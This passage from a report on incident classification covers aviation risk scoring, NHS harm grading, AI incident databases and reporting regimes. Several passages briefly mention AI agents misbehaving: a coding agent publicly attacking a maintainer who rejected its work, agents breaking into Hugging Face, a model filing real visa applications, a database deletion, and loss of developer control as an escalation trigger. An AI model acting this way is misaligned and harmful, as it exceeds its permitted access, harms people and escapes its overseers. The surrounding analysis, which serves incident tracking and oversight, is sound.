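By contrast, European aviation authorities grade an occurrence by its risk, not its actual outcome, under the European Risk Classification Scheme, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020). According to EASA (2024), authorities must either use the scheme or convert scores from another method, while companies may choose whether to use it.

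The coder first identifies the worst likely accident, choosing from ten types such as an airborne collision or a runway excursion. The type of accident and the number of people it could have killed determine a letter: X for more than 100 possible deaths, then S, M and I for fewer, and E for injuries that would not change anyone's life. (A is for occurrences with no likelihood of an accident.)

The coder then estimates how close the accident came to happening by going through eight barriers in order, identifying the one that stopped it and judging which later ones were still in place. Earlier barriers don't count, because they had already failed. The table shows the scores for an invented case in which two large airliners are on a collision course until a cockpit warning prompts the crews to turn away.

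| Barrier | Weight | The near-collision | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | Earlier barrier | 0 |
| Tactical planning | 2 | Earlier barrier | 0 |
| Regulations, procedures, processes | 3 | Earlier barrier | 0 |
| Situational awareness and action | 2 | Earlier barrier | 0 |
| Warning systems | 3 | Stopped the accident | 3 |
| Late recovery | 1 | Assumed to remain (the crews might have seen each other) | 1 |
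| Protections, including luck | 1 | Assumed to have failed | 0 |
| Low-energy occurrence | 1 | Not applicable to airborne collisions | 0 |

The total is 4 points, which the scheme converts to a barrier score of 2 on a scale from 0 (no barriers left) to 9. This makes the near-collision an X2, in the red band for high risk, with a numerical value of 10,000. A passenger who breaks an ankle on the boarding stairs, with no risk of anything worse, would be an E0, in the yellow band, with a value of 1,000. The near-collision scores ten times as high, even though only the broken ankle is legally an accident. Flight Safety Foundation quotes a similar comparison.

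Small judgements can change the result. If the coder assumed that luck might also have kept the two aircraft apart, the total would be 5 points and the score X3, which is yellow and worth 1,000. Coders must label each barrier's status as "known" or "assumed", so readers can at least see which scores depend on assumptions. The regulation reports no test of how often coders agree.

### England's separate grade for psychological harm

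The old English system had one grade that covered both physical and psychological harm. After feedback from staff, patients and families, NHS England split it in two. A patient who wakes during an operation might recover physically within a day but have nightmares for a year, and a single grade would not show which kind of harm they suffered. NHS England also wanted to find out whether psychological harm calls for a different response.

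The psychological scale has four grades, from none to severe, defined mainly by how long the distress lasts and how much treatment it needs. Pain counts as physical harm. Staff don't need to make a diagnosis, and they choose "no psychological harm" if they aren't aware of any. That answer therefore doesn't distinguish patients who said they were fine from patients nobody asked.

NHS England left grades of psychological harm out of its statistics for January to March 2026, as it had in earlier quarters, because it had low confidence in them while staff were getting used to the field. This was a sensible way to introduce an experimental field, though the grades already have legal effects, since moderate psychological harm triggers the duty of candour even if the physical harm was low.

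The way familiar severity grades are used can also change. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* shows that recorded deaths more than doubled when England changed incident reporting systems, but describes a real increase in harm as unlikely.

### Severity scales for AI incidents

The first version of CSET's taxonomy had five severity grades, from "negligible" to "critical", and most of them combined actual and potential harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, "moderate" covered both incidents that injured people and incidents that nearly did. A separate field recorded whether the incident was a near miss, but it was marked "unclear/unknown" for 44 of the 100 coded incidents, so an analyst often can't tell from the codes whether a moderate incident hurt anyone.

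CSET's next version separated these cases. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. If the car hits a pedestrian, the coder records a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way, it is a near miss, and if the crossing is empty, it is an issue. This version did not make the distinction for intangible harms such as discrimination, because news reports seldom contain enough detail. Coders also disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. It is debatable, for example, whether anyone was harmed when a camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball.

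Hoffmann and Frase left severity for a later version. CSET stopped coding incidents in June 2024, after nearly 300.

The OECD's division into incidents and hazards also keeps actual and potential harm apart, and the OECD defines more serious forms of each.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has the most detailed scale. A language model grades each incident from negligible to catastrophic in 13 categories of harm. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a trivial financial loss gets the same grade as a loss that no journalist mentioned.

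In the MIT AI Risk Repository's pilot, two experts graded 10 incidents on an earlier version with 10 categories. Their kappa was only 0.31, even though it was weighted to give partial credit for near agreement. Several models agreed with the experts' final consensus better than the experts had agreed with each other. For severity, the experts' agreement is a low standard for models to exceed, and the figure is uncertain because it comes from only 10 incidents.

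Numbers can make the grades clearer, but only for some harms. Slides published by NIST, the American standards agency, contain a five-level scale from an expert survey. Level 3 means 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. For intangible harm, it means "widespread / lasting impact", which leaves far more to the coder's judgment.

Legal thresholds are coarser still. California's has two grades, reportable or not. The EU sets different deadlines for different kinds of harm, which gives its reportable incidents a rough severity scale. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) objects to both approaches. California's figures for a catastrophic risk are clear but miss, for example, a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. The EU's "serious harm to a person's health" could cover those users, but it gives developers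 no measurable test of what is serious.

### Small harms to many people

Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria for international escalation on ten incidents, two of which consisted of many smaller harms. In one, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other was OpenAI's disclosure that around 500,000 people a week, about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

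Neither case reached level 4 out of 5 in any category of harm. Both reached level 3 in several, but the scale had no rule for combining categories. Gomez and colleagues still escalated both, after grouping the related harms and judging their combined severity. That seems the right result, but it depended more on the assessors' judgement than on the scale's wording, and other assessors might have stopped at level 3.

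England's form has a similar gap. If an incident affects more than 10 patients, staff only have to grade the worst-affected patient and can put the number of patients in the free text. An incident affecting 11 patients could therefore get the same coded grade as one affecting 11,000.

An AI schema could record the worst harm to any one person and the number of people affected in separate fields. Multiplying them into one score would require someone to decide how many distressed users equal one death. A regulator can set a threshold for the number of people without making that comparison. The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, for example, include thresholds of 100,000 clients or 10 per cent of users.

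A fixed threshold doesn't suit harm that continues every week without a clear beginning. If harm to half a million people a week exceeds the threshold, it will trigger an alert every week. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how banks monitor fraud, by acting when the level rises unusually far above normal. This would require developers to measure the same thing regularly. At present, OpenAI publishes figures on mental health risks and Anthropic publishes figures on "disempowerment potential", which overlap but differ.

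### Loss of control that injured nobody

A scale of actual harm gives a low grade to an incident in which an agent escapes its developer's control but injures nobody. Gomez and colleagues address this with a short list of events that must be escalated immediately, whatever harm follows: loss of developer control, theft of model weights, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They modeled the list on WHO's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

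The list removes the need to grade such events, but the people classifying incidents still have to recognise them. One of the ten incidents involved a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Gomez and colleagues classified it as an alert, a step below escalation. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, which would make it hard to tell whether a developer had lost control.

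### What a two-axis scale would need

AI incident databases need separate fields for grading actual and potential harm. The table shows how a coder might have filled them in for three of the events discussed earlier, soon after each became public.

| Event | Actual harm | Worst likely outcome | What prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car runs a red light at an empty crossing | None | Death of a pedestrian | Luck |
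| A model files 20 real visa applications | None known | Officials process false applications | Officials processed none of them, for reasons not public |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Intrusion into a company's systems, full extent not determined | Theft or destruction of data within the agents' reach | Not determined |

To grade actual harm, coders would need England's rule against speculation, a grade for each type of harm, and separate answers for "none", "unknown" and "not determined". They would also need permission to change the grade later while keeping the old one in the record.

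The potential harm from an AI agent is harder to grade because it has no obvious limit, whereas an aircraft's size limits how many people a crash can kill. One coder might think the Hugging Face agents could have stolen some files, while another might think they could have caused a catastrophe. A written rule could tell coders to consider only what the system could have done with the access and tools it had at the time. They would then choose from a short list of outcomes, as aviation coders do.

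The coder would also need an ordered list of barriers. For agents, the list might be the model's own refusal, limits on its access, human approval, automated monitoring, backups and luck. Each would need a definition and a "known" or "assumed" label. Numerical weights would be premature because nobody has good figures for how often each barrier fails.

In an agreement test, raters would probably agree least on the field for the worst likely outcome. If so, the database's owner could still use that field to decide which incidents to read first, as NHS England does with its speculative question, but leave it out of the statistics.

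## Revising categories while keeping trends comparable

If an AI database started grading potential harm separately, its older records would lack that grade, so nobody could tell whether near misses had become more dangerous than before the change. Most improvements to a taxonomy similarly make old and new records harder to compare. *Category drift* is a change over time in what a category contains, and it can happen even when the written definition stays the same.

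### How categories drift

Of the causes of misleading trends, rewritten definitions are the easiest to spot. Until October 2013, aviation coders filed a passenger's heart attack under "cabin safety events". Since then, according to *Aviation Occurrence Categories*, they have used a new category called "medical". An analyst who counted cabin events across those years could see a fall caused by the new category rather than by safer cabins.

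New software or a new workflow can have the same effect without any change in wording. Hospitals uploaded records by hand to England's old reporting system, NRLS, and for most of its last years the median record arrived 18 to 32 days after the incident. In the new system, LFPSE, the median record arrives the same day. A nurse who grades harm on the day of a fall knows less than a safety manager who checks the grade three weeks later.

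The number of reports in each category can also shift when different people do the reporting. Pharmacies sent in 98.9 per cent of the primary care records in NRLS, and family doctors' practices sent in 1.1 per cent. In LFPSE, up to the end of 2024, pharmacies sent in 71 per cent and practices 22.6 per cent. NHS England attributes much of the difference to most pharmacies joining the new system late, so these figures are not by themselves evidence that problems moved from pharmacies to family doctors' practices.

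The last cause is new technology that the old categories don't fit. A drone that crashes because its battery is flat has run out of energy, but it has no fuel. Without a rule, one coder might choose "fuel related", another "system failure" and a third "other".

### England's change of system

NHS England compared the average month in NRLS with the average month in LFPSE. The NRLS average covers January 2021 to September 2023, when that system still received most records. The LFPSE average covers July to December 2024, after every hospital trust had moved to it. The last column of the table shows how many records LFPSE would have received in each grade if every grade had grown at the same rate as the total.

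| Physical harm | NRLS, per month | LFPSE, per month | Change | LFPSE with equal growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3.4% | 163,497 |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +29.9% | 59,858 |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89.3% | 6,986 |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +86.9% | 728 |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128.0% | 633 |
| Total | 204,303 | 231,702 | +13.4% | 231,702 |

LFPSE received about 5,800 more records of moderate or worse harm each month than it would have if every harm grade had grown at the same rate. That excess is only 2.6 per cent of the number expected in the two lowest grades at that rate. When nearly all incidents are at the mild end of a scale, a small change in how staff grade them can double the numbers in the more serious grades.

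The thresholds were not supposed to change when NHS England kept the same five levels and renamed "death" as "fatal". But it also clarified the definitions, particularly the boundaries between low and moderate harm and between moderate and severe harm, and clearer definitions, if they work, will change how some people grade incidents. According to NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events service data principles* (2021), staff should choose "fatal" if the patient died and there is "at least a slight possibility" that the incident contributed. Anyone who used to reserve that grade for deaths the incident had clearly caused would now use it more often. The separate grade for psychological harm should have reduced the harm recorded in these LFPSE figures, because they exclude psychological harm and the old single grade included it.

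The rise in harmless incidents looks small partly because the table covers only records with a harm grade. The monthly average for all records rose by 22 per cent, to about 250,100. About 18,400 of these had no harm grade, and NHS England's preliminary analysis suggests that most of the ungraded records involved no patients. NRLS had almost no ungraded records, so staff using it presumably marked such incidents as "no harm". Adding LFPSE's ungraded records to its "no harm" grade would increase the rise in that grade from 3.4 per cent to about 16 per cent, but would not explain the extra deaths.

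### Which explanations fit the figures

NHS England offers four possible explanations besides a real increase in harm, and says there may be others.

One possible explanation is that hospitals used to confirm the harm grade before uploading a record, whereas LFPSE receives records live. The much shorter delay makes this plausible. However, staff can correct a grade later, and NHS England extracted the data in January 2026, more than a year after the last of these records came in. If hasty grading is the main cause, many hospitals had still not corrected their grades by then.

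Another possible explanation is that staff who were new to the system coded less accurately. Even random mistakes would inflate the counts for rare grades, because harmless incidents are so much more common. If staff marked one harmless incident in 400 as fatal, they would add more than 370 recorded deaths a month, over half of the increase.

NHS England also suggests that hospitals gave less priority to recording incidents with little or no harm, perhaps because of a new national framework for responding to incidents. This could raise the *share* of serious incidents, but it can't explain why the *number* of recorded deaths more than doubled, and it fits poorly with the 30 per cent rise in low-harm records.

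The fourth explanation is that the mix of reporting organisations changed. Primary care can't account for much of the change in the figures. It sent LFPSE 22,153 records in three and a half years, and even if all of them had arrived in the last six months of 2024, that would be about 3,700 a month, fewer than the rise in moderate harm alone. Other newcomers might matter more. NHS England has published monthly figures for hospital trusts by harm grade, so an analyst could test this explanation by rebuilding the table for trusts alone.

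### What a double-coded sample would have shown

NHS England published its last official statistics from NRLS in October 2022 and its first from LFPSE in April 2025, a gap of two and a half years. In the meantime, most organisations that moved to LFPSE seem to have kept sending records to NRLS. In June 2024, NRLS's last month, the two systems together received 288,405 records, more than in any other month of the four years. Some of these records may be duplicates, or hospitals may have been clearing a backlog.

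NHS England doesn't yet know how many incidents were reported to both systems, because the records are mostly free text and nothing links the two datasets. If each incident had been given the same ID number in both systems, the double reporting would have produced a large, useful set of incidents graded under both. Instead, NHS England had to leave nine months of data out of its comparison.

It would have been better still for NHS England to plan a sample, drawing 400 records from each of the five grades. Deaths made up only about 0.3 per cent of NRLS records, so a random sample of 2,000 would contain just five or six. Two groups of trained reviewers could then have graded the same descriptions, one using the old definitions and the other the new. Any difference between the groups would show the effect of the wording. Comparing the grades reviewers gave under the new definitions with those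 ward staff entered in LFPSE for the same incidents would show the effect of the software, the workflow and the staff's inexperience. If the grades differed little in both comparisons, the likely explanation would be that hospitals were reporting different incidents, or that more patients were coming to harm.

The sample would also let analysts convert old totals into new ones. If $N_i$ is the number of records in old category $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the share of them that coders put in category $j$ under the new rules, the expected number in the new category is:

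$$N'_j = \sum_i N_i \, p_{ij}$$

Suppose reviewers moved 5 per cent of the low-harm sample to moderate harm. The same share of all 52,780 low-harm records would be about 2,600 a month, or nearly half of the rise in moderate harm. With 400 records in the sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 7 per cent, or roughly 1,600 to 3,700 records a month. This estimate is imprecise, but good enough to tell whether the wording was a major cause.

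The 2021 data principles warned users not to treat the two datasets as one continuous series, which was sound advice but gave them no way to connect the two. NHS England could draw a sample of descriptions from both systems and have reviewers grade them under a single set of definitions, without seeing the original grades. The reviewers wouldn't be able to ask ward staff what had happened, but they could tell whether staff now use "fatal" for cases they would once have graded lower.

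### Aviation's published record of changes

The CAST/ICAO team prints a record of changes at the front of its list of occurrence categories. In the December 2017 edition of *Aviation Occurrence Categories*, the record goes back to June 2004, and each entry gives the date, version, category and what changed.

The revision history of the CAST/ICAO aviation occurrence categories shows how the team added drones without starting again. Version 4.2, from October 2011, put failures of the data link to an unmanned aircraft under "system/component failure". Version 4.4, from April 2013, extended the definition of an occurrence to unmanned aircraft that have a design or operational approval. Version 4.7, from December 2017, added exhausted batteries to "fuel related", so a drone with a flat battery belongs in that category. An analyst who finds a rise in fuel problems in 2018 can look up this change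 in the revision history and check whether drones account for the rise.

Some changes come with guidance on old data. When the team created a category for bird strikes in October 2008, it suggested that users replace "other" with "bird" in old records of bird strikes. The medical category has a note on where coders used to put passengers' illnesses. But the category for navigation errors, added at the same time as the medical one, has no such note, so readers can't tell where coders used to put those errors.

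The same version number can also refer to different sets of categories. Version 4.1.4 covers changes made in both September and October 2008, but bird strikes became a category only in October. If a database stored only the version number, its users couldn't tell whether "other" under version 4.1.4 included bird strikes.

### Shorter lists at the Defense Department

The U.S. Department of Defense shortened its version of HFACS after O'Connor and others found that coders agreed poorly on its 147 nanocodes. King (2015), in *A Comprehensive Effort to Arrive at an Optimally Reliable Human Factors Taxonomy*, describes how a team looked for codes that investigators rarely or never used, merged codes and rewrote definitions until 109 were left. The team also wrote a step-by-step checklist, which student investigators tested and criticised. Version 8.0, issued in May 2022, has 101 codes. That is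 just under a third fewer than the original 147, close to the cut O'Connor had suggested.

It is unclear how much this improved agreement. King reports a very good kappa of 0.847, but only for the broadest level of the scheme, and O'Connor's criticism was about the finest. King also concludes that more work is needed. The Air Force switched to version 8.0 on 1 April 2023, and Mehringer (2023), in *Department of the Air Force transition to DoD HFACS 8.0 early April*, gives more reliable coding as one of its aims, but nobody appears to have published an agreement test of that version.

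The department had also changed how investigators arrive at a code. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) Version 7.0*, software takes them through a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the environment was a factor, and each yes leads to a short group of codes. They must choose nanocodes for the most serious mishaps, but for classes C and D they only have to answer the questions. This is a sensible compromise, since broad answers are more reliable and minor mishaps seldom get a thorough investigation, but analysts can't use nanocodes to follow trends across all mishaps.

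Each revision also broke some comparisons. Version 8.0 moved misreading an instrument from sensory misperception, which is a precondition, to performance error, which is an unsafe act. If pilots misread their instruments as often as before, the statistics will still show more unsafe acts and fewer preconditions. The guide to version 8.0 labels this code "Formerly PC505", so an analyst who notices can correct for the move.

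Other changes have no label. Code AE102 meant "checklist not followed correctly" in version 7.0, but in version 8.0 it also covers procedures, so a comparison across the two versions will probably show an increase. The "complacency" code that O'Connor had criticised was still in version 7.0 but is missing from version 8.0, where the definition of "inattention" includes a false sense of security. Some cases of complacency are probably now coded as inattention, but the guide doesn't mention this.

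### When most AI incidents become "other"

An AI incident database built in 2016 might have given its coders six choices for the technique behind a failure: hand-written rules, decision trees, support vector machines, convolutional networks, recurrent networks and "other". Most incidents that year would have fit one of them. The transformer appeared in 2017, and nearly all of today's chatbots, coding agents and translation programs use it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that incidents involving these systems would all go under "other". Some coders might instead choose "recurrent networks", because older language software used them, which would make the change in technology harder to notice.

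Adding "transformer" to the list of technologies would help only briefly, because most new incidents would then fall into that one category, including ones as different as a sexist translation, a deleted database and a break-in at another company. Sidhu and colleagues treat this as an open problem, since a list based on technology needs continual revision to stay useful, and those revisions make trends impossible to follow.

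A taxonomy can partly solve this problem by using fixed categories only for things that change slowly, such as what happened and who was harmed, and recording the technology as facts, such as the model's name and exact version. Analysts can then look up the technique the model used and sort old records by whatever distinction matters by then.

Open-ended tags are a weaker solution. The first edition of CSET's taxonomy for the AI Incident Database used them for tools and techniques. The most common tag, "machine learning", appears on 19 of 100 incidents and provides very little information. Another common tag, "open-source", isn't a technique.

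Kumar and colleagues handle a similar problem well in the Agent Incident Registry. They keep a detailed description of how each incident began, and fixed rules then assign the record to one of eight families, such as a malicious component or a physical cause. The rules leave 113 of the 487 records in "other", which is a lot for a new list. But because the registry keeps the original descriptions, the team can add a family and rerun the rules without rereading the sources.

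### Two editions of CSET's harm taxonomy

CSET's taxonomy has had one major revision. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, announced the first edition in July 2021 and wrote that CSET had applied it to every incident then in the AIID. The AIID now shows 100 incidents with first-edition codes. CSET applied the second edition to nearly 300 incidents from June 2022 to June 2024.

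Besides separating actual from potential harm, the new edition lets readers see how much its definition of AI harm affects the results. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show counts for all coded incidents and for those that meet the definition. For example, race was a basis for differential treatment in 43 coded incidents, 37 of which met the definition. Publishing both counts is good practice because readers who prefer a looser definition can still use the data.

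The first edition recorded race as a basis for unevenly distributed harm in 23 incidents, and the second in 43. This increase doesn't show a trend, because CSET coded far more incidents the second time and had also reworded the question.

The autonomy field can be converted only approximately. The first edition graded autonomy as high, medium or low. The second uses levels 1 to 3, with level 1 the most autonomous, so an analyst who assumed that 1 meant "low" would reverse the results. The middle categories also differ. In the first edition, "medium" meant that a person oversees the resulting action, but level 2 requires a person who watches and can override the system in real time. If an employee reviews a system's decisions the next morning, a coder might choose "medium" in the first edition and level 1, fully autonomous, in the second.

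Hoffmann and Frase explain that the 2021 taxonomy is the first edition, but the AIID's page for it calls it the second. Any incidents already coded under both editions could be used as a sample for building a crosswalk, the table that maps old categories to new ones, provided users can tell which edition each code comes from.

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) addresses some of these problems. It favours taxonomies whose owners will maintain them and keep applying them to new incidents. Its criteria also include unique identifiers for categories and, ideally, a mapping to other major taxonomies. It does not require version numbers or a record of changes, though these would take a taxonomy's owner very little work.

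### Permanent numbers for records, replaceable codes

Software security has a way to revise classifications without losing track of the flaws being classified. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) gives each publicly known flaw its own number, and a separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), gives each *type* of flaw a number. If analysts decide that they put a flaw under the wrong type, they change the CWE number assigned to it but keep its CVE number, so patches, news stories and court filings that cite the CVE number still refer to the right flaw.

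Kumar and colleagues also keep an incident's identifier separate from its classification. The Replit database deletion is AIR-2025-0061, and it will keep that number even if its classification changes. The identifier contains only a year and a serial number. If it also contained a code for the cause, a new finding about the cause could make it wrong. When two records in the registry turned out not to involve AI, the team labelled them as such instead of removing them, so a reader who follows an old citation will find an explanation.

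The classifications are a separate layer. One of them maps records to a list of ten risks for AI agents from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. This crosswalk has its own version and includes the reason for every mapping. It covers 451 records and marks the other 36 as out of scope. When OWASP revises its list, the team can write a new crosswalk and keep the old one beside it.

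Without labels for the origin of each code, a later user might mistake all 451 mapped records for human judgements. Of these records, 271 keep at least one code that a curator had chosen earlier, 175 have codes from rules alone, and five have a manual override. Kumar and colleagues caution that complete coverage is not the same as validation.

Categories need permanent numbers as much as records do, so a category whose definition changes should get a new number. The Defense Department widened AE102 but kept its number. With a new number, analysts could have seen that the old and new counts measured different things.

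### A procedure for revising an AI taxonomy

An AI database or regulator could revise its categories in six steps:

1. Give every change a new version number, and publish the date, the old wording, the new wording and the reason. Include clarifications, because they can also change how people code.
2. Store the version, the date and the coder next to each code, and keep old codes when adding new ones. If a language model does the coding, record the exact model and its instructions, because a new model is in effect a new coder.
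3. Write the crosswalk before the new version takes effect.
4. Have coders apply both versions to the same sample of records, with extra records from the rare categories, and publish how many moved and where.
5. Switch on a fixed date. If two systems have to run side by side, use the same record number in both.
6. Mark the break on every chart that crosses it.

A crosswalk has to say what kind of change each category went through, because some changes are much easier to undo than others.

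| Change | Example | How to compare old and new data |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | "Death" became "fatal" in England | Treat them as one category, if the sample shows that coders use them alike |
| Merged | Version 8.0 of the Defense Department's scheme combines five codes for illusions and disorientation | Combine the old codes, counting each mishap once |
| Split | Bird strikes left "other" | Reread the old "other" records, or put bird strikes back into "other" |
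| Moved | Misreading an instrument went from preconditions to unsafe acts | Move the old records to the new level |

Splitting a category takes more work than merging two, because someone has to read the old records to reclassify them. If bird strikes were previously coded as "other", for example, a table that maps old categories to new ones can't be used to identify which "other" records were bird strikes. Merging requires no rereading, so it makes sense to start with slightly finer categories than the published statistics need, as long as coders can agree on them.

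Public AI databases hold thousands of records, not the 30 million that NRLS collected, so a language model could recode all of them under a new version of the taxonomy in a short time. The owner would still need people to check a sample, with extra attention to the categories that changed, and should publish the recoded series beside the original. A regulator could recode companies' confidential reports the same way, although it would have to run the model on systems it controls.

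The schedule should be predictable. The CAST/ICAO team issued three versions in 2013 and then none until December 2017, a gap that may suit aviation but would be too long for AI. A reasonable timetable would allow new usage notes every quarter and new categories only on 1 January, so each calendar year has a single list. Between revisions, coders could describe new kinds of incident in free text under "other". If more than about a tenth of a quarter's records were coded that way, the owner should promptly read them to see what they have in common, and draft a category in time to test it before January.

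## Getting organisations to report in a common format

An incident database will hold few incidents if organisations report them in another format or not at all, even if its categories are carefully revised. American hospitals can choose whether to use the Common Formats. Aviation companies in the European Union must report incidents by law, and their forms share one taxonomy. American pilots can report confidentially to NASA, which has no power over their licences.

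### A voluntary format in American hospitals

When a hospital investigates one of its own mistakes, it produces documents that the patient's lawyer would want as evidence. Some states protect doctors' reviews of each other's work, but the American Health Law Association (2020) notes that most of these laws are limited in scope and that many states have none. Congress therefore passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which created a federal protection and a new kind of organisation to receive the protected material.

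A *patient safety organization* (PSO) collects reports from the hospitals that sign up with it, analyses them and advises on prevention. It can be a consulting firm, a nonprofit or a health care provider, but not an insurer or a regulator. AHRQ decides which organisations qualify but doesn't fund them. Anything a hospital prepares for its PSO and sends to it becomes legally privileged, so a court generally can't order the hospital to hand it over. The privilege does not cover original records, so if the morphine overdose had happened in an American hospital, the patient's lawyer could still obtain the chart, which would show the dose and the antidote. The hospital's analysis of why nobody was free to check the pump would probably stay private.

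PSOs can pass reports on to the Network of Patient Safety Databases, which is meant to reveal national patterns. A contractor first removes identifying details, so neither AHRQ nor any other part of the health department sees them. PSOs may collect reports in other formats, but the network accepts only reports in the Common Formats.

Hospitals like the local half of this arrangement. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), a survey by the health department's inspector general, found that 59 per cent of general hospitals worked with a PSO, and 97 per cent of those considered it valuable. One hospital fixed a faulty device after an alert from its PSO. Hospitals also like "safe tables", private meetings where they discuss their mistakes. One PSO said its members hesitated to submit reports but would talk in a protected setting. These are hospitals' own opinions, so they are only weak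 evidence that patients became safer.

The national database has done badly. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, 31 of the 74 patient safety organisations (PSOs) that answered its survey could not contribute because they did not use the Common Formats. Only 18 PSOs had ever submitted data, and three of them had sent 87 per cent of the records.

The HHS inspector general reviewed the programme again in 2025 in *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, which reports that between 3 and 13 patient safety organizations (PSOs) submitted data each year from 2010 to 2022. In 2023, 23 of the 44 PSOs that said they worked with hospitals collected reports in the Common Formats, but only three of the 44 had submitted data in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports in 2022, while one PSO said it collected 500,000 a year.

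Even the figure of 23 overstates how common the format is. Of the five PSOs the inspector general interviewed, four used modified versions and the fifth didn't use the formats at all.

### Why hospitals and PSOs held back

Duplicate work was the most common complaint. Among hospitals that did not work with a PSO, 83 per cent gave overlap with federal reporting as a reason and 80 per cent gave overlap with state reporting. The 2025 review gives the example of patients' falls. Hospitals already report these to Medicare, the federal insurance programme, which uses the data to adjust their payments. One PSO found that data nearly useless for preventing falls, so its hospitals had to collect a second set. Even with a shared form, Medicare and the PSO would need different information about the same fall.

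Doubts about legal protection also discouraged hospitals from reporting. In 2014 Kentucky's highest court held that the privilege did not cover reports that hospitals create to comply with state law, and Florida's highest court reached a similar conclusion in 2017. State inspectors working for Medicare have sometimes asked to see privileged material. Some hospitals also fear that the health department would punish them for events in the national database, even though the department cannot see who reported them.

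PSOs also disagree about what counts as a preventable harm, so their totals can't simply be added together. The Common Formats were supposed to solve this, but many PSOs found they fitted badly. In 2019, HHS OIG found that 40 of the 74 PSOs said the formats captured too little information and 31 said they captured too much. A rehabilitation hospital, for example, would want to know whether a patient fell during physiotherapy, but a form written for general hospitals doesn't include that question. One hospital filed as many as half of its events under "other", and one PSO said the figure could reach 80 per cent.

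PSOs also got little in return for submitting data. The national analyses mostly show broad trends, such as how many events of each type occurred, and more than half of the PSOs could not see how submitting data would benefit them or their members.

In 2019 the inspector general recommended that the database accept other formats. AHRQ refused because existing formats were difficult to take in, though it said it could reconsider if the technology allowed. It had designed the Common Formats for combining data nationally, not for meeting every hospital's needs. Its position is sound in one respect: if one PSO's "moderate harm" includes cases that another would call mild, adding more data would make the totals larger but less meaningful. But a database with data from three PSOs is a poor guide to the country's hospitals, even if its definitions are consistent.

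HHS's inspector general has more recently suggested having AI translate reports into the Common Formats, or using a "federated" system, in which every organisation runs the same query on its own data and sends only the result. The federated system would help with confidentiality because the reports would never leave the PSO, but it wouldn't make the definitions consistent. A query for moderate harm would still count whatever each PSO calls moderate. AHRQ says it lacks the resources for such a system, and in March 2026 the inspector general still listed its own recommendations on alignment and technology as unimplemented.

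### A legal duty in European aviation

European aviation had some of the same problems when its rules were looser. A 2003 directive required occurrence reporting, but each country wrote its own law to implement it. In 2011 the European Commission asked the 27 member states how this was going. Of the 26 that replied, 23 had problems, according to the Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012).

The states complained most often about protection for people who report incidents. Some states received few reports because people feared prosecution or blame from their managers. Six states found that other EU rules imposed overlapping reporting duties with different deadlines and recipients, and eight were unhappy with unclear instructions and poor data. States also coded events differently. The central database held a huge number of records, but 12 states had never used it, partly because confidentiality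 rules hid the narratives. Without the narratives, nobody could check whether events had been coded correctly.

The 2014 regulation applied directly in every member state from November 2015. Organisations must keep their reports in databases compatible with ECCAIRS and its taxonomy, and national authorities send the information to the central database. In return, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* gives the people who report, and those named in reports, several protections:

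- Authorities may not record personal details in their databases.
- Authorities and companies may not use occurrence information to assign blame or liability.
- Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of what a reporter has told them.
- Subject to their criminal law, states should not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only because someone reported it.

The protections against penalties and proceedings do not cover wilful misconduct. They also do not cover people who seriously disregard an obvious risk and profoundly fail in their professional responsibility, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. A controller who misheard a call sign would keep the protection, but one who was drunk on duty would probably lose it. People in aviation call this approach "just culture". Each state must name a body that staff can complain to if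 their employer punishes them for reporting.

The duty is also fairly easy to carry out. EASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting in Support of Safety Intelligence* (2026) describes a single European portal with five forms, including one for flight operations and one for technical problems. A company can fill in a form, upload a file exported from its own safety software, or connect that software to the portal so that reports transfer automatically. The portal converts answers on its web forms into the shared taxonomy. By contrast, 47 of the 74 American PSOs had difficulty translating their data into the Common Formats. Europe's better software may matter nearly as much as its legal duty, but the European system has both, so their effects are hard to separate.

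### What changed after 2015

The Commission found a "notable increase" in reports after the regulation came into force. EASA's figures show more than 350,000 reports in 2024, the most in any year since 2016. But the rate stayed between 32 and 35 reports per 1,000 airport movements over the last four years of data, while air traffic was recovering from the pandemic, so the growth in those years seems to come mainly from more flights rather than a greater willingness to report problems. EASA's series starts after the regulation took effect, so it can't show how large the original increase was.

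The regulation's effect on safety is less certain. The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation came into force, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)733* (2020). The Commission concluded that the regulation had probably contributed, but could not separate its effect from the effects of other aviation safety measures.

Some of the old problems remained. Eleven states had failed to name a body to protect reporters, and the Commission opened infringement cases. In a small company, colleagues can often work out from the circumstances who was involved, even when names are removed. Some authorities spent so much time collecting and processing reports that they had little left for analysing them. An AI regulator with a small staff could easily have the same problem.

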